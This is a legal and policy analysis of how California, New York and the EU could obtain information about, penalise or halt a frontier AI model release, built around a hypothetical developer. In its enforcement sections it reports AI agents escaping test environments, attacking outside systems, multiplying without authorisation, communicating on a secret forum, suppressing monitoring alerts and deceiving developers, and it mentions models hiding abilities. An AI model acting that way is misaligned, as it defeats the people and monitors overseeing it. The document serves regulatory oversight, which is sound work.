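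A regulator may first learn of an incident from the press for at least two reasons. The company may know about the incident but not report it, perhaps because its lawyers think the Act doesn't cover testing. A clearer rule would help with that. Or the company may not know about it. Virkkunen suggested that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing, and Anthropic missed its own three cases until it reviewed old tests. If a reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, as California's does, shortening it from 15 days to three doesn't help with incidents the company hasn't discovered.

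It is doubtful whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no such harm has been reported. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Diário de Notícias, the agents multiplied without authorisation and exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a secret forum, which might qualify. But OpenAI could argue that escaping a poorly secured test environment is not deception, or that the episode did not show such a risk.

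### Before the decision or after it

Only the EU requires notice that may arrive before training starts, and whether it does depends on when Lab B "knew" how large its run would be. At the latest, the notice arrives in the third week of the run, which is still early enough for an official to interrupt it.

No fixed deadline requires developers to send any of these authorities a document before they start using a model internally. The schedule for the state summaries isn't tied to when models come into use, so a developer may start using a new one at any point between two summaries. The EU notice from March is a partial exception, since the Commission at least learns from it that a model is coming.

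On the evening of 19 September, the authorities differ in what they know about the release. The Commission has known of the model for six months, but it may not know the release date and doesn't yet have the model report. DIGIT has a six-day-old incident report if there was an incident, and otherwise only general documents. The Office of Emergency Services has a summary from June that does not cover the new model, and it can read a framework that Lab B may have changed since. The Californian incident report is not due for another six days. Unless the tester has told them, officials in Sacramento will probably learn of the release when the public does.

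## Enforcing the California and New York laws against a developer

Suppose the safety tester at Lab B rings California's whistleblower hotline on 13 September. He reports that the company promised in its safety framework that any model with expert-level knowledge of biology would have a filter to block requests for help making dangerous viruses. The new model has that knowledge and the filter does not work yet, but management has decided to release it on 20 September anyway. California and New York both require Lab B to follow its own framework. Their officials' options before the release depend on what counts as a violation and what a court may order.

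### Violations of SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was harmed, but the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

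A missing document is the easiest violation to prove. The document must also be "compliant", so a framework that skipped one of the ten required topics would be a violation too. A violation is harder to prove when the framework covers every topic but is weak, because the California Legislature requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic without setting a minimum standard. Even a statement that "senior management will consider appropriate safeguards" would describe an approach.

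A false statement has to be material, which roughly means that it matters to the people relying on it. The developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless company is still liable. To defeat this defence, the Attorney General has to find out what the company knew, usually from its emails and test results. SB 53 doesn't give him the power to demand these, so he would have to use his investigative powers under other laws.

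A failure to report an incident can be hard to prove, because the Attorney General must first show that the event fell into one of the law's four narrow categories. A developer may therefore have no duty to report even an alarming near miss.

The duty to follow the framework matters most for Lab B, because it makes the company's own safety promises legally binding. But it also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises when they next revise their frameworks. If Lab B had promised only to "take reasonable steps" against misuse, the tester's information would be much less useful to the state.

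SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Lab B left out the filter because a contract with a federal laboratory required an unfiltered model, it could rely on this exception for that customer but not for the public release.

### What a California court may award

The penalty under California's SB 53 is at most one million dollars per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a rival company, or the family of someone killed with the model's help, would have to sue under another law. SB 53 also overrides local rules made since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, cannot enforce its own ordinance of that kind.

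The penalty clause does not mention injunctions. The omission looks deliberate, since the legislature wrote detailed rules on injunctions for whistleblowers into the same act but none for the Attorney General.

The California Attorney General might rely on two provisions at the end of the act to seek an injunction. One requires courts to construe the act liberally, but this is unlikely to be enough, because a judge would have to add a remedy that the enforcement clause does not contain. The other provision is more useful because it preserves rights and remedies under existing law. He could therefore sue under a different statute that allows injunctions, such as the state's Unfair Competition Law, if he meets that statute's conditions.

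Under SB 53 alone, if the Attorney General won completely against Lab B, the company would therefore have to pay a penalty but could keep selling the model without the filter. The Attorney General might sue again over the continuing breach, though the act doesn't specify whether a second month without the filter is a second violation.

### How New York divides enforcement

New York's Attorney General can bring almost the same case as California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S. 8828, lists the same four failures and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It bars private lawsuits under the act and does not mention injunctions.

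The two states differ slightly in what a framework must contain. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, although Morrison Foerster describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. A sentence about senior management considering appropriate safeguards might meet California's requirements but not New York's. The New York Attorney General could then sue over the vague framework itself, even if the company had not broken it.

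DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, can impose one kind of penalty without going to court. If a large frontier developer operates without a current disclosure statement, files one with false information or fails to pay its share of the office's costs, DIGIT can charge it what it owes after a hearing. It can also add $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or the false information is uncorrected, which would be a negligible expense for a company the size of Lab B. The act does not authorize an order to shut down a company for operating without the statement.

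DIGIT's power to write rules is more promising. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, and the act gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT may also adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It could use a rule to define "in detail", so that Lab B would have to state which safeguards it will use, at what level of danger and by what stage. Such exact promises would make it easier to prove that the company broke them.

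DIGIT might also be able to use the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". If DIGIT required each company to list the models it was training or about to release, a new model would arguably be a material change, and Lab B would have to file again. A developer would reply that the act lists what the statement must identify and that the legislature did not intend anything like a list of products. That is a fair argument, and a developer that ignored the rule would probably risk no more than the daily penalty.

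DIGIT's rulemaking powers would not let it halt a release. A rule requiring Lab B to wait for the office's approval would go beyond reporting and publication. The general power to implement the act wouldn't support such a rule either, because no provision of the act requires approval. Even a rule requiring a particular safety test might be difficult to enforce. The Attorney General can seek penalties over documents that the act requires, probably including those required by a DIGIT rule. A test is not a document, so a developer that skipped it might face no penalty unless it had promised the test in its framework.

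### The deployment ban that New York repealed

New York's legislature originally chose a much stronger law. The Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, as Andrews reported for a privacy professionals' association. That bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place before deployment.

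The Attorney General could ask a court for injunctive or declaratory relief for a violation, as well as a penalty. Declaratory relief is a court's formal ruling on what the law requires of the parties, without an order to do anything. Even such a ruling could have been useful against a company that insisted its framework did not require a certain safeguard.

The bill would also have made it easier to prove a case. A developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If the Attorney General had asked for the safety protocol (the bill's name for the framework), the developer could have redacted only what federal law required.

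The June bill would have given the New York Attorney General a real chance of stopping Lab B's release. It let the Attorney General sue "for a violation", and Lab B would have argued that it could not violate a ban on deployment a week before deploying. The state would have answered that an injunction is of little use if it can only come after the harm. The state's argument seems stronger, because courts often restrain threatened acts.

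The state might even have avoided that dispute, because the bill defined deployment to include a developer's own use of its model, except to train or develop that model, evaluate it or other models, or comply with the law. Lab B's staff had used the new model since 5 July. If some of them were using it to write software for customers, Lab B had already deployed it. But the Attorney General would then have had to show that use by the company's own staff created an unreasonable risk, which is harder than showing that a public release would. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a judge would have had to decide how much risk was too much, probably quickly and with experts on both sides.

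A training run would have stayed outside the ban even then, because training did not count as deployment.

The June bill lost these powers through a procedure unique to New York. MultiState (2025), a newsletter on state legislation, explained that the governor can agree to sign a bill in return for changes, which the legislative leaders then introduce as a separate bill. No law obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but no legislature has yet tried to go back on the deal. Governor Kathy Hochul has asked for such amendments to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

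Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill followed in January 2026 and became law in March. It repealed and replaced the entire article of law that the act had created. The table compares the two versions.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended |
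|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No |
| Developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment, with exceptions | Does not count as deployment |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Injunction or declaration against a developer | Yes | No |
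| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office that can write rules | No | Yes |

The amendment also removed the June bill's coverage of smaller models that developers train on a frontier model's output at a computing cost of more than five million dollars. And it narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. The June bill required them to report a critical failure of technical controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

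In exchange, New York got a specialised office and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, neither of which the June bill provided for. An office that can write rules may also keep up with the technology better than a court. But DIGIT cannot use its rules to restore the ban, and the repeal weakens any claim that the present act contains an unwritten power to stop a release. If the Attorney General asked a judge to find such a power, Lab B's lawyers would point to the injunction clause that the legislature removed.

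### The week before Lab B's release

On 13 September, Lab B has probably not violated either state's law. It promised in its framework that a model with expert-level knowledge of biology would have a filter when released, and it has not released the model. Management intends to break this promise, but the penalty clauses cover a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework and do not mention one that plans not to comply.

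A differently worded promise could put Lab B in breach earlier. If the framework required the filter to work before employees used the model, Lab B broke that promise on 5 July. If it promised that outside experts would test the filter at least four weeks before a release, Lab B broke that promise on 23 August. An official who wants to act in time should therefore look for promises that fall due during development. Neither state requires frameworks to include any, so she will find fewer than she would like.

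Lab B could also commit a violation by making a false statement about its compliance. If a journalist asks about the filter on 15 September and the company replies that the new model complies with every part of the framework, the Attorney General could act on that statement without waiting for the release. Declining to comment would not be a violation of this kind.

Lab B might try to avoid the problem by deleting the promise on 19 September and publishing the change within the 30 days that both states allow. It would argue that the new version takes effect when management adopts it, since otherwise the 30 days would make no sense. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old promise binds Lab B until the new version is public. The statutes do not settle this. Lab B's argument fits the 30-day rule better, but a judge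 may disapprove of a company deleting a safety promise the night before it is due.

On 13 September, California's Attorney General can call Lab B's lawyers, warn the company that he will sue if it goes ahead, and start an investigation. He can pass the tester's warning to other parts of government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, and can prepare a lawsuit for the afternoon of 20 September. The state's Office of Emergency Services can do less, because it reviews incident reports and a missing filter isn't an incident.

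In New York, DIGIT can call one of the three contacts in Lab B's disclosure statement. The RAISE Act makes that person responsible for receiving the state's inquiries but doesn't explicitly require the company to answer them. The Attorney General can issue the same warning as her counterpart in California. Neither she nor DIGIT can use the act to delay Lab B, even by a day.

A warning may still have some effect. Once Lab B has a letter describing the missing filter, it can't plausibly claim that it overlooked the promise, and a judge might treat a knowing breach as more serious. The company's directors may also prefer a two-week delay to a public dispute with two attorneys general. But if they decide to release the model anyway, the states can't block the release and can only seek penalties afterward.

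### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Lab B's promise was clear, but in a real dispute, the company and its critics may disagree about what the framework promised. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the Midas Project, the model had reached the high-risk level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying it.

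OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The company had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

OpenAI wrote the promise, then explained what it meant in a document released with the model. If companies could always do this, the duty to follow a framework would barely constrain them. But a court doesn't have to accept the company's explanation. The Attorney General could argue that the ordinary meaning of the published text counts, whatever the company intended, or that the explanation changed the framework, so OpenAI had to publish and justify the change.

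OpenAI would have a respectable defence. Judges are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, though the act's instruction to construe it liberally weakens that argument. OpenAI's statement about the framework would also fall under the good-faith exception if its reading was reasonable. The Midas Project's reading may be right, but OpenAI's admission of ambiguity suggests both that a reader could fairly have expected the safeguards and that the company could fairly have thought them unnecessary.

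Whoever is right, the dispute began after OpenAI deployed the model. To raise it earlier, an official would have needed to know that the model had reached the high-risk level, that OpenAI planned to leave out the safeguards, and how OpenAI interpreted its own framework.

### State enforcement up to December 2026

California does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53's penalty clause in the law's first eleven months. New York could not have brought a case, because its law's duties do not begin until January 2027. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's recent AI laws.

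The California Attorney General's first big case against a frontier developer's safety practices relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped.

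According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). These figures come from OpenAI's own account and are not a count of confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

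SB 53 seems to cover some of these events. The law prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and an agent that deceives its developer to disable monitoring comes close to one kind of critical safety incident. But the Attorney General would have had to connect the events to a catastrophic risk, which is hard because nothing on that scale happened to Hugging Face.

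The remedies probably mattered as well. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the alleged nuisance, an order he could not get under SB 53. He also asks for the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation, so he probably did not choose the other laws for the size of their individual penalties.

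In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem since the attack. But Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, and that those already known "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

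Other states have also turned to general laws. After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI and suggested that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Scripps News reported that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users, but those cases concern a product that has been on sale for years.

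The Californian suit suggests that a state may need much longer than the seven days Lab B's tester gave it. The attack happened in July. Bonta announced his investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and filed the complaint about seven weeks later. At that point, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

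## Demanding information and testing a model under the EU AI Act

Under Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand a developer's internal documents and test its model. SB 53 does not give California's Attorney General this power. None of these articles lets the office stop a release, but an official needs evidence to order a halt, and there are few other ways to get it for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

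Suppose that on 17 March 2027 an official at the AI Office received Lab B's notice of its training run. Lab B's staff will start using the model on 5 July, and the company plans to release it on 20 September.

### Complaints and alerts

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply with the Act. It also gives companies that build products on someone else's model a right to complain, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A bank that runs its chatbot on one of Lab B's models might notice weak safeguards before any regulator does. Its complaint would not be legally binding, but it could give the office a factual basis for an inquiry. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers,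 so Lab B's tester could send his warning there as well.

The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Under *Article 90*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel must approve it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

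An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but does not oblige it to. The panel will also find it hard to raise an alert about Lab B's model before the release, because its members can't see the model. They can ask the Commission to request information from Lab B if a third of them agree and the panel needs the information for its work.

### Requests for documents

The official can write to Lab B without waiting for a complaint or an alert. *Article 91*, on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but it can skip this if time is short.

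It is less clear what happens if Lab B does not answer. For certain AI systems that the office supervises itself, Mondaq describes two kinds of request. A company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request by formal decision is stricter, and an incomplete reply can also lead to a fine.

For models, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". Still, Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its first requests to model developers "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one. Mondaq describes the risk of a fine for ignoring a request without mentioning a second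 one.

The article partly supports both accounts. It requires an answer, but the warning about fines that every request must carry covers only incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Lab B could probably gain a few weeks by ignoring the first request, but this would be risky because insufficient information is one of the two grounds on which the office may test a model.

Christoph points out that the Commission has said it will place more trust in developers that sign the Code of Practice, and will send other developers more requests, and more detailed ones. That is sensible when staff are scarce, but the office may then look less closely at a signatory whose next model is dangerous.

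### Access to the model

The AI Office can check a developer's account of its own model by evaluating the model under *Article 92* of the Act, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to assess compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the highest category. The second ground is quicker because the office does not have to request documents first. The article mentions a qualified alert as a typical reason for using the second ground, but the office can act without one.

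The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand. The table shows what testers could do with each.

| Access to | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer's software does |
| Source code | Read the software around the model, such as its filters |
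| Weights | Retrain the model to find out what it can do once it stops refusing requests |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check the security of the servers, and whether the model under test is the one in use |
| System state | Inspect and change what happens inside the system while the model is answering |
| Internal versions and tools | Work with the model as the company's own staff do |

The Commission may demand every level of access that employees have, and the list allows it to go further. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that Lab B can't comply by offering a line too slow for thousands of test questions. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testers checking whether Lab B's biology filter works mainly need to send the model dangerous questions through the programming interface, so Lab B could fairly object to handing over the weights for that. They would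 have a much better case for demanding the weights if they were trying to find out whether the model hides some of its abilities.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If Lab B could read the test questions, it could train the model to answer them safely while leaving it just as dangerous on similar ones. Some questions might also contain information about weapons that the Commission would not want to leave on a company's servers.

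If Lab B refuses access, the Commission can fine it, but Article 92 gives officials no power to enter the building and copy the weights. The office has stronger powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For those systems, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. An inspection of Lab B's current chatbot might reveal useful information about the company's safety practices, but officials could not use it just to search for the new model.

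### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can invite applications and keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use an ordinary procurement procedure. If it had a list, it could choose experts for Lab B's model without a new competition.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer. It must also consider contracts with Lab B or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which matters because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that make them. Lab B may object to an expert in writing. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime, but the Commission may end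 the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Testing before the release

Article 92 does not expressly require a model to be on the market before the AI Office evaluates it. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its powers before it opens formal proceedings, and the Commission's urgent orders can include keeping a model off the market. Such orders would be much less useful if the Commission could never examine an unreleased model. Lab B's notice from March also suggests that the Act covers unreleased models, because it would be odd for the Act to make a company report a model during training if it did not yet apply to that model.

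Lab B would rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development, and its lawyers would cite the Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico, who ruled out applying the rules during testing. The Commission can make a reasonable case for testing the model early, but it would have to explain why its own official suggested otherwise.

A request for documents has a firmer basis. Article 91 covers information needed to assess whether the developer complies, and Lab B already sells older models in Europe. The official can ask how the company decides which safeguards a model needs and who may approve a release without them. Lab B would probably have to answer these questions about its older models, and she would learn a good deal about the new one from the answers. She could also test an older model that has the same kind of filter.

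Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a length for an evaluation. The Commission sets each deadline case by case and may extend it if the developer gives good reasons. If the official requests documents in April, receives them in May, finds them insufficient in June, and demands access from 5 July, the testers would have eleven weeks before the release. That might be enough, but only if she starts early, the experts are ready, and Lab B does not fight the demand in court.

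If she first learns about the broken filter from the tester's warning on Monday 13 September, a deadline set that day starts to run on Tuesday, which leaves four working days before the release. A team with its questions ready might test the filter in that time if Lab B cooperated, but it could not determine whether the model deceives its developer.

### From voluntary access to formal requests

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on what companies offered. In May, OpenAI said it intended to give the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to any discussion of access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). With voluntary access, the company chooses the model, the date and how much the testers see. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Commission spokesman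 Thomas Regnier said at the time that the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed" once the Commission's powers began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. She said about twenty others had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and what data they had used for training,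 and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

In the safety requests, the office asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and what they do with outside safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release, Euractiv reported. These questions are good for learning how a company generally works, but only some would help an official decide whether to stop a particular release.

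The inquiry into the agents that had reached outside systems was more specific. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin.

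At a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel discussed the incidents with Virkkunen. She also mentioned cases at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico. The panel then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the European Commission confirmed on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By early November, the companies had received further questions about the incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

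By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations should cover. The office had taken about ten weeks to go from its first requests to its further questions in early November. Lab B's staff use the new model for eleven weeks before its release, so if the office moved at the same pace, it would still be asking questions when the company was ready to launch.

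The comparison may be a little unfair, since the powers were new and the companies had many incidents to explain. But some of the office's supporters also want it to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

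### The AI Office's capacity

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

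This may be enough because so few companies build the most advanced models. If about ten developers received the safety requests, the unit has roughly four people for each. The panel and outside experts can help with specialised tests, and the Commission can demand access to the developer's servers, so it doesn't need to buy the chips to run a frontier model itself.

Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. He compares it with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition law. It opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office also has to supervise AI systems that developers build on their own models and those inside very large online platforms,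 which leaves less time for testing new models.

Virkkunen has said that advanced models are increasingly difficult to assess and that the work requires a lot of expertise and enough time, according to TVN24. The office sent developers its requests together with guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. If the companies follow the guidance, the office can rely more on tests by outside evaluators, though these evaluators will usually work under an agreement with the developer.

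The office could probably examine one worrying model thoroughly if it started early and had outside help, but it does not seem to have the staff to test every major release. If the official persuaded her colleagues to spend the summer of 2027 on Lab B's model, they would have little time for other developers' models.

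## Keeping a model off the EU market

Suppose the official now has evidence that the biology filter on Lab B's new model does not work, and she wants to keep the model off the EU market until the filter is fixed. The Commission has two powers she could try. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a developer change, restrict or withdraw a model. Article 5(3) of the Commission's own implementing regulation lets it make an urgent order before it has finished investigating. Such an order comes closer than anything else in the three main laws to stopping a release beforehand, but the Commission might have to defend its right to make one.

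### The measures the Commission may request

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

A compliance request can cover the duties in Articles 53 and 54, but not those in Article 55. Article 53 contains the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 contains the extra duties for the most capable models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The official could therefore make a compliance request if Lab B's documentation were incomplete, but not to get the filter repaired.

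To achieve that, she would have to request mitigation. The Commission may do so only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Neither the tester's warning nor alarming passages in Lab B's documents would be enough.

Oddly, the most drastic measure has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 allows the Commission to take an untested model off the market but not to ask for a better filter on it. Lab B would argue that a ban is not "necessary" when a filter would be enough, and that the Commission cannot use a ban to avoid an evaluation. This is a good argument against a permanent withdrawal, but a weaker one against a restriction that lasts only until the tests are finished.

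It is also uncertain whether the Commission can use Article 93 before a release. No one can withdraw or recall an unreleased model, so the Commission would have to rely on its power to "restrict the making available" of the model. The legislature was more explicit in the rules for AI systems that developers build on their own models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, refers to decisions "prohibiting or restricting" the supply of such systems. A developer could argue that the legislature left out prohibition for models on purpose. The Commission could reply that a total restriction is still a restriction, and that it would be absurd to have to allow a release before stopping it.

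The AI Office could act against the chatbot instead of the model. It has had exclusive powers over such systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. But it would have to find a breach of the rules for systems, and the most demanding of those, for high-risk systems, do not start to apply until December 2027. Some high-risk systems will then need an outside assessment before they go on the market. The legislature did not require such a check for models.

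### Whether a request binds

Unlike Article 91, which expressly obliges developers to comply with information requests, Article 93 does not expressly oblige them to comply with the measures it covers. But under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.

A request is in effect an order if a company can be fined for ignoring it. Christoph also reads the article this way, writing that the AI Office can "require" a developer to act. At a press briefing in September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

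If Lab B refuses, the Commission cannot itself switch the model off. It has to open proceedings, send Lab B its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply under the implementing regulation. (The draft allowed 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).) Only then can the Commission impose a fine, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

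### Commitments made binding

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during this dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies offer to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

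Lab B might offer to hold the model back until outside testers confirm that the filter works. Lab B would avoid a finding against it and keep some control over the timing. The official would get a specific promise, which Lab B could not rewrite the night before the release as it might its safety framework. She would not need an evaluation first, because only a mitigation request requires one. This may be the most realistic way to delay a release in Europe, but the offer has to come from Lab B, which has little reason to make it unless it expects something worse.

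A binding commitment is also harder to enforce because Article 101 does not list broken commitments among the conduct the Commission can fine. The Commission may reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. To impose a fine, it would probably treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure under Article 93, or fine Lab B for the underlying infringement. The EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, avoid this problem by expressly listing broken commitments.

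### The urgent order

Interim measures under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation may include keeping a model off the market, so an order can come before the model's release. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission has to make an urgent order before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. If the official's colleagues open a case against Lab B too early, they may lose the power to make an urgent order in that case. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) called this limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models take a long time and the danger may become clear only halfway through. The Commission kept the limit in the final text.

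The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus clearly poses such a risk. Lab B might argue that the Commission has known about the model since March and created the urgency by waiting. The official could answer that the March notice contained no information about a filter, and that she acted as soon as she learned the filter was broken.

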